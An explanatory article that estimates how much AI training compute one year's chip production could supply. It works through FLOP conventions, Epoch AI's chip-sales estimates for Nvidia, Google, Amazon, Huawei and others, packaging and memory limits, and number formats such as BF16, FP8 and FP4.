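# Estimating how much training compute one year's AI chip output could supply

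## The question and the basic calculation

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers do to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 took about 2.3e21 (2.3 × 10^21) FLOP to train and the later GPT-4 about 2.1e25, almost ten thousand times as much. Specialized processors, called AI chips or accelerators, do nearly all of this arithmetic, and manufacturers can ship only a limited number of them in a year. The question is how many FLOP a single training run could use if developers devoted one year's AI chips to it.

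Forecasters ask how much training compute a year's chip output could supply because chip supply limits the largest possible training run and responds slowly to demand. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates that a chip factory takes three to five years to build, and component shortages sometimes delay production further. A large company can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips, but the total supply eventually limits it. The question also matters for regulation, because governments have written FLOP thresholds into their rules. Longterm Wiki lists 1e25 FLOP for the EU AI Act and 1e26 for US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Estimating how many developers could cross such a threshold in a given year requires starting from the chip supply.

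### Operations and rates

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation: a sign, some digits, and an exponent that places the decimal point. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is one FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilometers measure distance. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip works, as kilometers per hour measure speed. (The speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits store each number.)

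Published figures often blur the rate of operations with the count, because "FLOPS" with a capital S can mean either. Construction Physics uses it for the rate, while NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* uses it for the count. When a source gives a number of "FLOPS", the safest check is whether the number is per second or a total over some period.

The NVIDIA guide also explains a counting convention that can make an estimate wrong by a factor of two if overlooked. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of products of pairs of numbers, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition together in a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add. NVIDIA counts that instruction as two operations. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × N × K fused multiply-adds, or 2 × M × N ×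 K FLOP. For two square matrices with 8,192 rows each, that is about 1.1e12 FLOP, which takes a chip running at 1e15 FLOP/s roughly a millisecond.

Counting a multiply-add as two FLOP is a convention. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 paper by Jaime Sevilla and four co-authors, uses it because chip specification sheets generally do, but notes that some profilers (programs that measure what a chip is doing) count a multiply-add as one. The paper was published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. Both sides of the calculation should use the same convention. If the chip's rating counts a multiply-add as two operations and the training run's compute counts it as one, the chip will seem to have twice its real capacity.

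### What a training run computes

A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* describes training as feeding the model an input, comparing its output with the correct one, and using the difference to adjust the parameters by a method called gradient descent. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the correct output is whatever comes next. The chips repeat this process over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

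Training a standard language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass uses about 2 FLOP, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. The backward pass uses about 4, because it calculates how the error depends on each layer's parameters and on the layer's inputs, and each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives total training compute for these models as 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data. A model with one trillion parameters that sees 20 trillion tokens once would need about 1.2e26 FLOP.

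This is why FLOP make a good unit of cost. Once developers have settled on a model and a dataset, they have more or less settled the number of operations, whichever chips they use. More chips, or faster ones, finish the same work sooner. Chip-days lack this property: 20 GPU-days now buy far more arithmetic than 20 GPU-days bought ten years ago. (GPU, for graphics processing unit, is the common name for Nvidia's type of AI chip.)

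### The formula

A chip's specification sheet gives its peak throughput P in FLOP/s. If factories produced N such chips during the year, together they could perform N × P operations per second. Over a training run of T seconds, that comes to N × P × T FLOP.

Two corrections follow, both plain fractions without units. Chips wait for data, wait for each other, and sometimes break down, so over the whole run they complete only a fraction U of the operations they could have done at peak. U is the utilization. And no single run gets every chip, so S, the share, is the fraction of the year's chips that the run uses. The compute budget C is then

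C = N × P × T × U × S

A round example shows how the quantities build up. The values are chosen for easy arithmetic and describe no particular year.

| Factor | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| N, chips shipped in the year | 1,000,000 chips | 1e6 chips |
| P, peak throughput | 1e15 FLOP/s per chip | 1e21 FLOP/s |
| T, run length | 100 days = 8.64e6 seconds | 8.64e27 FLOP |
| U, utilization | 0.4 | 3.46e27 FLOP |
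| S, share | 0.2 | 6.9e26 FLOP |

So a million chips that could do 8.64e27 FLOP at peak give a single run about 6.9e26 FLOP, roughly a twelfth of the peak figure. That is still about 33 times the estimate for GPT-4. Because the formula is a product, an error in any factor changes the answer by the same proportion. If the utilization is 50% too high, the answer is too. The time must be in seconds because P is a rate per second, and leaving it in days makes the answer 86,400 times too small.

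The same formula can estimate how many chips a given amount of training compute requires. At these settings, one chip contributes about 3.5e21 FLOP in 100 days, so a developer would need about 2,900 chips (0.3% of the million) to reach the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP and about 29,000 (3%) to reach 1e26.

A real year's output mixes chips of different speeds, so N × P becomes a sum over chip types, N₁P₁ + N₂P₂ + ..., and the rest of the formula is unchanged. With 600,000 chips at 1e15 FLOP/s and 200,000 at 2.5e15 FLOP/s, the sum is 6e20 + 5e20 = 1.1e21 FLOP/s. If some types run much less efficiently than others, each type needs its own U inside the sum. Analysts often express the total as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines this H100-equivalent, or H100e, by peak 8-bit throughput, which is 1,979 trillion operations per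 second for the H100. If the speeds in the mixed example were 8-bit ratings, the chips would total about 556,000 H100e.

### From a known run to a possible one

Researchers first used this multiplication to estimate the compute used by models that already existed. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey OpenAI published in 2018, covered well-known AI systems. Where OpenAI had enough detail, it counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of GPUs by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained on two GPUs for between five and six days. At 1.58e12 FLOP/s per GPU and 33% utilization, that gave about 5.0e17 FLOP. Counting the operations directly gave about 4.7e17.

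Sevilla and his co-authors describe a general method called GPU time, which estimates compute as training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization. Their worked example is OpenAI's image model iGPT-L, which its developers said took roughly 2,500 days of work on Nvidia V100 chips. A V100 peaks at 125e12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Multiplying that rate by 2,500 days, 86,400 seconds per day and an assumed utilization of 30% gives 8.1e21 FLOP. For a few models they could apply both this method and direct counting, and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI still prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at the utilization. A 2022 paper by other researchers, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, restates the GPU-time formula with 30% as a reasonable baseline for utilization.

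The same equation can also estimate hardware from compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) took the reported compute of the largest training runs, assumed 40% utilization, and calculated the size of the machine each run would have needed.

An estimate of the training compute a year's chip output could supply starts with the number of chips produced. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives an example in which one lab gets a quarter of 2 million H100s and runs them for six months at 2e15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization, which gives about 6e27 FLOP. The arithmetic is the same as in the GPU-time method, but the inputs are much less certain. Somebody knows how many chips a finished run used and for how long, but both must be assumed for a possible run. The lab's share of the output must also be assumed, whereas the GPU-time method doesn't need it because it starts with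 the chips used in the run. Direct counting cannot check the estimate either, because nobody has yet fixed the model or the dataset.

### Output, stock and actual runs

N is one year's production, which is easy to confuse with the installed stock, the chips accumulated over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a total of more than 15 million H100e, which covers all the AI chips sold in recent years by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

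When sales grow this fast, though, the newest year's chips make up most of the stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at around 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and estimates that the world's stock tripled that year. If so, 2025's output was about two-thirds of the stock, or some 13 million H100e. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a later Epoch AI estimate that the peak 8-bit capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. That would make the newest twelve months' chips about three-fifths of the total. The 4.6-fold growth in the article's headline refers to the capacity to serve AI agents to users, so it would be the wrong figure for a training estimate.

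A developer can train on older chips as well as new ones, so a year's output does not strictly cap the largest run. If the stock of chips triples in a year, including the older chips raises the available compute by half. The delay between a chip leaving the factory and starting up in a data center reduces the available compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

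Actual training runs have used far less than either total. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay on the future growth of compute, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips at 0.3e15 FLOP/s each, for about 2e25 FLOP. Those figures imply a run of 32 days at peak speed, or a plausible 80 days at a utilization of 0.4. The essay estimates that the next generation of models, including xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used around 100,000 H100s in 2024 and possibly 3e26 FLOP. Epoch AI cited projections that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s that year, so a run of that size would have used 5 to 7% of them.

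Compute figures for actual training runs are often estimates themselves. Epoch AI bases its figure for GPT-4 on secondhand reports of the hardware and duration, and gives it its lowest confidence rating, which means the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower.

### Ceilings and forecasts

In the round example, the million chips could supply at most 8.64e27 FLOP, and only if every chip joined the run and none ever stood idle. Setting U to 0.4 lowers that total to one engineers could reach. Setting S to 0.2 reflects a judgment about how companies will divide the chips among themselves, and between training and other work. A forecast must also consider whether some developer will want a run of that size, pay for it, and find the electricity.

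The compute that could go to training can be much less than the total capacity of AI hardware. The economic model in *GATE* (2025) uses a starting value of 1e28 FLOP for training. This is about a factor of ten below two earlier estimates of total capacity, one of about 1e29 FLOP for the world and one of at most 1e22 FLOP/s for all AI hardware, which comes to about 3e29 FLOP over a year. *GATE* made the reduction because it considers it unlikely in practice that all of that capacity could go to training. The factor of ten is a round guess, and the paper allows for another factor of ten of uncertainty either way.

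The ceiling also depends on how much manufacturing capacity one assumes will go to AI chips. Epoch AI considered a case in which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, devoted all of its most advanced production lines to AI chips until 2030. The largest possible training run at the end of the decade was then about ten times larger than in the main projection, which assumed that TSMC would also keep making phone and computer processors.

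The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that by 2030 chip production could support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, while the existing growth in training compute would lead to a run 10,000 times the size. It therefore concludes that chip production is unlikely to halt this growth before 2030, provided that investment keeps up.

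## How many chips a year's output contains

Chip companies publish their revenue every quarter but rarely say how many chips they sold, so analysts usually have to infer N. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of quarterly sales by chip model. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. It leaves out gaming cards and the in-house chips of companies such as Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that all the omitted AI chips together probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

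"Output" can mean chips that factories have finished, chips that customers have received, or chips running in data centers. Epoch AI tries to count chips that customers have received and could install, and N has the same meaning here.

### From revenue to units

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the computing power in the database, so the count of Nvidia chips matters most. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports for "compute", the part of its data-center business that excludes networking equipment, and removes 1 to 5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter. It then divides each model's revenue by the model's average price to estimate the number of chips.

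A simplified calculation for Nvidia's fiscal year 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, starts with the company's compute revenue of $102.3 billion. If 97% of that came from hardware, hardware revenue was $99.2 billion. Nvidia's new Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion, all in the last quarter. The H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, made up about 13% of sales, or $12.9 billion. That leaves $75.3 billion for the H100 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

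| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Units at the high price | Units at the middle price | Units at the low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3B | $25,000–32,000 | 2.35M | 2.67M | 3.01M |
| H20 | $12.9B | $10,000–15,000 | 0.86M | 1.06M | 1.29M |
| Blackwell (B200) | $11.0B | $33,000–42,000 | 0.26M | 0.30M | 0.33M |
| Total | $99.2B | | 3.5M | 4.0M | 4.6M |

The middle price is the geometric mean of the two ends (the square root of their product). For a given revenue, a higher price means fewer chips, so if the top price is 28% above the bottom price, the highest unit count is also 28% above the lowest. The highest and lowest totals slightly overstate the uncertainty because they require all three price estimates to be wrong in the same direction. In its full model, Epoch AI instead draws prices at random from their ranges many times and reports the spread of the results.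 It estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000.

The price ranges are wide because Nvidia no longer publishes list prices and sells its chips in several forms. Published figures for the H100 run from $20,000 to $40,000. Some include the rest of the server, and in one breakdown of parts, a complete eight-chip server cost 38% more than the chips alone. If much of Nvidia's compute revenue came from complete servers, dividing it by the price of a bare chip would overestimate the number of chips. Epoch AI thinks other companies assemble most of the servers, and it widens its price ranges to cover the remaining uncertainty.

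Nvidia has provided one direct check on Epoch AI's estimates. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October of that year. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, which rounding doesn't explain. Epoch AI suggests that the Blackwell prices it assumed may be too high, or that it assigned some Blackwell revenue to the older chips.

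The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia's disclosure helped to set the estimate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team fixed a coding error that had made prices in the model higher than intended. The corrected estimate of Hopper chips was higher than the number Nvidia said it had sold, so the team raised its price assumptions slightly, which almost cancelled the effect of the fix.

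### What packaging and memory allow

Manufacturing capacity provides a second way to check a chip count. An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the dies busy. It also needs advanced packaging to join the two. Nearly all high-end AI chips use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Whichever of the three is in shortest supply limits how many chips manufacturers can finish.

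Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate database of chip components converts a number of chips into the parts they required:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield is the fraction of packages that work. It appears in both formulas because a failed package also ruins the memory attached to it. Assuming a round 20 packages per wafer and a 95% yield, a million chips need about 53,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the packaging lines could process 580,000 to 625,000 wafers for the chips sold in 2025, enough for 11 to 12 million chips under the same assumptions. Larger packages would mean fewer chips, since fewer fit on a wafer.

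The memory supply doesn't set a fixed number of chips either, because chips carry different amounts. The whole HBM market was worth about $35 billion in 2025. Nvidia's B300, the later version of Blackwell with more memory, has 288 gigabytes. At $15 per gigabyte, that memory costs about $4,300 per chip, so the year's supply could have equipped at most 8 million B300s. The same supply would have been enough for 29 million H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each.

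In March 2026 Epoch AI reported that packaging and memory, not logic dies, were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. A later revision lowered the shares slightly, to about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use most of the advanced logic, so an AI chip designer that wanted more could outbid other customers. Packaging and memory had hardly any other customers to outbid, so making more chips required more capacity.

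The component in shortest supply changed during the year from CoWoS packaging to memory. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. As TSMC expanded capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, their share fell to around 85%. Memory became scarcer at the same time because the newer chips carry more of it. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious limit as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process.

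Epoch AI calculates component use from its own chip counts, so these percentages are not independent of the sales estimates. They are most useful for setting an upper bound on the number of chips sold. If the true number sold around the end of 2024 had been 30% higher than estimated, the four designers would have needed more packaging capacity than TSMC had. The bound is approximate because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity and the figures come from industry reports.

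A count based on factory output also includes unsold chips. When the US government restricted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down inventory that Epoch AI estimates at 600,000–700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia also held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of the year. All of these chips used packaging and memory in 2024 and 2025, but they don't belong in N until they ship.

### Three counting errors

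The most direct mistake is to count dies as chips. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but according to the small print, this counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs because it contains two dies. There were 3 million chips in the usual sense. Specification sheets give the speed of the whole chip, about 2.5 times that of an H100, so multiplying that speed by 6 million would give 15 million H100e instead of 7.6 million. Nvidia's "superchips" can cause an undercount. A GB200 superchip holds two Blackwell chips and a conventional processor, so a count of GB200s may be half the number of AI chips.

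Estimates also disagree because they include different products. For 2024, published guesses at Nvidia's output ranged from 1.5–2 million H100s to 4–5 million GPUs. Dividing Nvidia's fiscal 2025 compute revenue of $102.3 billion by the price of an H100 gives roughly the upper figures, 4.1 million chips at $25,000 each or 5.1 million at $20,000. But some of that revenue came from cheaper or more expensive chips. For calendar 2024, Epoch AI estimates 2.67 million H100s and H200s, 0.96 million H20s and 0.2 million B200s. The total of 3.8 million is close to the upper guesses, but counting all those chips as H100s would overstate their computing power. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the 0.96 million H20s add only 0.14 million H100e. All of Nvidia's chips for the year come to 3.3 million H100e.

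Even a company's exact unit count can combine different products. Cambricon's annual report lists sales of 117,436 units in 2025, and the growth rate in the same report implies about 39,000 in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about 25,000 of the 2024 units were AI accelerators. The rest appear to have been small embedded chips that sold for about 471 yuan each, compared with roughly 46,600 yuan for an accelerator.

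The largest known error in the database came from inferring a total from one visible part of it. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and said in a note that it was relatively confident the total was above 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure the following month.

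The original estimate started from two large data centers that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements suggested that they held about 1 million Trainium2 chips in total. To estimate the worldwide total, Epoch AI assumed that these sites held 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 capacity and that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of all Trainium2 capacity. Combined with the uncertainty about the sites themselves, those ranges gave a total of 1.3 to 2.7 million chips. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the sites would have held about 58% of all Trainium2 chips, but Amazon's figure implies about 74%. The estimate for the two sites may therefore have been roughly right, and the estimate for chips elsewhere too high.

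### Fiscal years

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is named for the year it ends in, so "fiscal 2025" is mostly calendar 2024. Treating it as calendar 2025 causes a large error because sales are growing so fast. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and $111.0 billion in just the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. The offset is different for Google's chips because estimates for them depend on the accounts of the chip designer Broadcom, whose fiscal year ends around the beginning of November.

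Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. The worked example gave 0.30 million Blackwell chips for a quarter that ended on January 26, 2025. About 71% of that quarter fell in 2024, which gives 0.21 million chips for 2024, close to Epoch AI's 0.20 million. A new product sells slowly at first, so the true number for 2024 was probably lower.

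### Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascends

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys. It designs them with Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture and sells them to Google, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom sold about $20 billion of AI semiconductors in its fiscal 2025. Custom processors made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Google probably bought around 90% of them, for roughly $12 billion.

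The price of a TPU is also an estimate. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the parts and applies Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price that remains after production costs. A TPU v6e, Google's main chip of 2025, costs Broadcom about $1,750 to make. At a 50% margin the price would be $3,500, and at 65% it would be $5,000. The same revenue would correspond to 30% fewer chips at the higher price.

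The mix of TPU models is also uncertain, which affects estimates of computing power more than estimates of the number of chips. The v6e costs Google about one and a half times as much as the older v5e but has almost five times its peak speed. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about how quickly Google switches from one model to the next and about Broadcom's margins, which raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5% but its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

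Broadcom's revenue is also becoming harder to attribute to Google. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that the company's AI semiconductor revenue was $16.7 billion in the third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip in the same quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, so a growing share of that revenue may come from customers other than Google.

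For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI has no revenue model and combines outside analysts' estimates. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascends, most of them the newer 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910C and the slower 910B. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000, though it may have covered only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Epoch AI uses 800,000, which it converts to 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval excludes the Commerce Department's figure, and Epoch AI warns against taking its Huawei unit ranges too literally.

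### Output by maker and year

The annual totals below are sums of the quarterly estimates, in millions of chips, with millions of H100e in parentheses. The Amazon figures use the corrected Trainium2 count.

| Maker | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.29 (1.10) | 3.84 (3.32) | 3.58 (6.69), to October 26 |
| Google | 1.02 (0.19) | 2.19 (0.73) | 2.35 (2.17), to November 2 |
| Amazon | no estimate | 0.5–1.3 (0.2–0.4) | 1.1 (0.7) |
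| AMD | no estimate | 0.48 (0.55) | 0.31 (0.47), to September 30 |
| Huawei | no estimate | 0.45 (0.18) | 0.80 (0.53) |
| Cambricon | no estimate | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.11 (0.03) |

Amazon's range for 2024 is wide because analysts' estimates for its older chips run from 200,000 to 1 million. The difference matters little for training compute, since each of those chips has about a fifth of an H100's speed.

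The 2025 column is incomplete because Epoch AI made these estimates in January 2026, before several companies had reported their last quarter. If Nvidia, Google and AMD kept selling at their most recent rate through December, the six makers together sold about 9.6 million chips in 2025, or 13 million H100e. This total agrees with the output implied by the tripling of the world's stock that year.

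Epoch AI's 90% intervals for one chip model in one quarter typically extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, though those for Nvidia chips are narrower. The total for a year should be more certain than most of its parts, but a wrong assumption about prices affects every quarter, so the errors don't fully cancel. A range of 11 to 16 million H100e for 2025 seems reasonable. The upper half may be more likely, because replacing Epoch AI's Hopper and Blackwell counts with Huang's would add almost 1 million H100e.

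The number of chips produced in 2025 was only 15 to 30% above the 7.5 to 8.3 million of 2024, but their total computing power in H100e grew about 2.6-fold. The average chip sold in 2025 was about twice as fast as the average chip sold in 2024. Nvidia's output grew by about 13% in chips and 2.6-fold in computing power. Projecting N from the number of chips, with speed per chip held fixed, would have missed most of the growth.

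### Growth since 2024

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 the rate had been roughly sixfold, as Nvidia increased H100 production after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found growth of 3.3-fold per year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but it fitted a single trend to all the data since 2022, including the 2023 surge. The choice of period greatly affects projections, because two years of growth multiplies output by about 11 at the 3.3-fold rate but only about 6 at the 2.5-fold rate.

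The most detailed figures available by maker for 2026 are for Google. Epoch AI estimated 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's third-quarter TPU shipments at roughly 800,000, about 65% more than in the second quarter, which implies around 480,000 in the second. The third-quarter chips amount to 2 million H100e, almost as much as Google's recorded total for 2025.

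The combined figures for all makers suggest similar growth. The quarterly estimates add up to about 12 million H100e sold by the middle of 2025. If that stock then grew 2.6-fold in a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, customers received 19 or 20 million H100e in the twelve months to June 2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold per year, output for all of 2026 would be a little over 30 million H100e.

More packaging capacity can explain only part of that increase. Industry forecasts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. If capacity rises steadily through the year, the 2026 average will be about 1.6 times the 2025 average. To raise output 2.5-fold, chip designers would also have to increase the computing power per wafer by over 50%.

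Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a pause between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from Rubin in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

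## Operations per second per chip and the choice of number format

P, the number of operations a chip can do per second, depends on the number format. An H100 peaks at about 989 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 1e12 FLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 with 8-bit numbers. Two estimates for the same chips can therefore differ by a factor of two even if they assume the same utilization and run length. Epoch AI's earlier example of a lab with a quarter of 2 million H100s used the 8-bit rate, 2e15 FLOP/s per chip. At the 16-bit rate, the same chips would supply about 3e27 FLOP instead of 6e27.

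### Range and precision

A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign and splits the rest between the exponent, which sets how large or small a number can be, and the mantissa, which holds its digits. If the total number of bits is fixed, a format with a wider range has room for fewer digits.

FP16 and BF16 split their 16 bits differently. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, while BF16, which Google developed for machine learning, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, also has 8 exponent bits, so BF16 covers the same range as FP32 but with much less precision.

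| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4e38 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4e38 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

The smallest positive number that FP16 can hold is about 6e-8. Many gradients, the corrections that the backward pass calculates, are smaller than that and become zero. Engineers can avoid this by multiplying the error by a large constant before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by the same constant afterwards. BF16 makes this scaling unnecessary because it can hold positive numbers as small as about 1e-38. It is less precise than FP16, but neural networks still train well with it, and BF16 became the usual 16-bit format for training large language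 models.

FP8 comes in two versions, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their number of exponent (E) and mantissa (M) bits. In its H100 white paper, NVIDIA recommends E4M3 for calculations that need more precision and E5M2 for those that need more range. FP4 has only seven positive values: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It is usable because each small block of numbers shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks those values to fit. In NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, 16 numbers share one 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes about 4.5 bits.

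### Why the rate usually doubles

AI chips do most of their arithmetic in matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. A matrix unit can receive only so many bits from the chip's local memory in each clock cycle. If each number uses half as many bits, twice as many numbers arrive per cycle.

A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. BF16 has eight significant binary digits, counting a leading 1 that isn't stored, and E4M3 has four. An E4M3 number takes half as many bits as a BF16 number, but its multiplier needs only about a quarter of the area, so two such multipliers fit easily in the space of one BF16 multiplier. Designers have usually chosen only to double the rate, which matches the supply of data, but Nvidia's Rubin generation departs from that choice.

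### Mixed-precision training

A developer who says a model "trained in BF16" normally means that the inputs to the matrix multiplications were in BF16. Other parts of the calculation keep more bits, which is why engineers call the method mixed-precision training. A training step works roughly as follows:

1. The chip makes a low-precision copy of the model's parameters.
2. The matrix units multiply low-precision numbers but add up the products in a longer format, usually FP32.
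3. The chip rounds the results and passes them to the next layer.
4. After the backward pass, the optimizer (the part of the program that adjusts the parameters) applies the correction to a master copy of the parameters in FP32.

Using the longer format for sums keeps the running total from getting stuck. Suppose a matrix unit added 8,192 products, each equal to 1, and kept the running total in BF16. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so the total would stay at 256. An FP32 total would reach 8,192 exactly.

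The master copy solves the same problem for the parameters. If a parameter equals 1 and each training step should raise it by 0.001, a BF16 parameter stays at 1 because the next larger number it can hold is 1.0078. An FP32 master copy reaches 2 after a thousand steps. Micikevicius, Narang, Alben and colleagues tested this on a Mandarin speech-recognition model in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017). With an FP32 master copy, training in FP16 matched full FP32 training. When they updated FP16 parameters directly, accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms.

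The longer formats add little to the FLOP count because nearly all of the operations are in the matrix multiplications. The value of P to use is therefore the one listed for the format of the multiplied numbers.

### Reading a specification sheet

"FP16 throughput" can still mean several things. A chip has ordinary arithmetic units as well as matrix units, and both handle FP16. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, NVIDIA lists 78 teraFLOP/s on the ordinary units, 312 on the Tensor Cores, and 624 on the Tensor Cores with sparsity, a feature that assumes half the weights are zero. A reference table by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood gives the H100's corresponding figures as 134, 989 and 1,979. The highest is about 15 times the lowest. Only the middle one is suitable for estimating a 16-bit training run. (FP32 rates on the ordinary units, which some forecasts start from, are lower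 still.)

The table below gives dense peak rates for Nvidia's main data-center chips, in teraFLOP/s per chip. Where Nvidia publishes only a sparse rate or a total for eight chips, the figures come from dividing it to get the dense rate per chip.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | none | none |
| H100 PCIe | 757 | 1,513 | none |
| H100 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | none |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
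| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

The H100 comes in two versions. The PCIe version plugs into an ordinary server slot and draws about half as much power as the SXM version, which sits on Nvidia's own circuit boards. Estimates that give a single speed for "the H100" almost always use the SXM version's speed. The H200 has the same arithmetic speeds as the SXM version.

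The growth in P since the A100 depends heavily on the number format. The BF16 rate rose 13-fold from the A100 to Rubin, but a developer who moved from BF16 on the A100 to FP4 on Rubin would get 112 times as many operations per second per chip.

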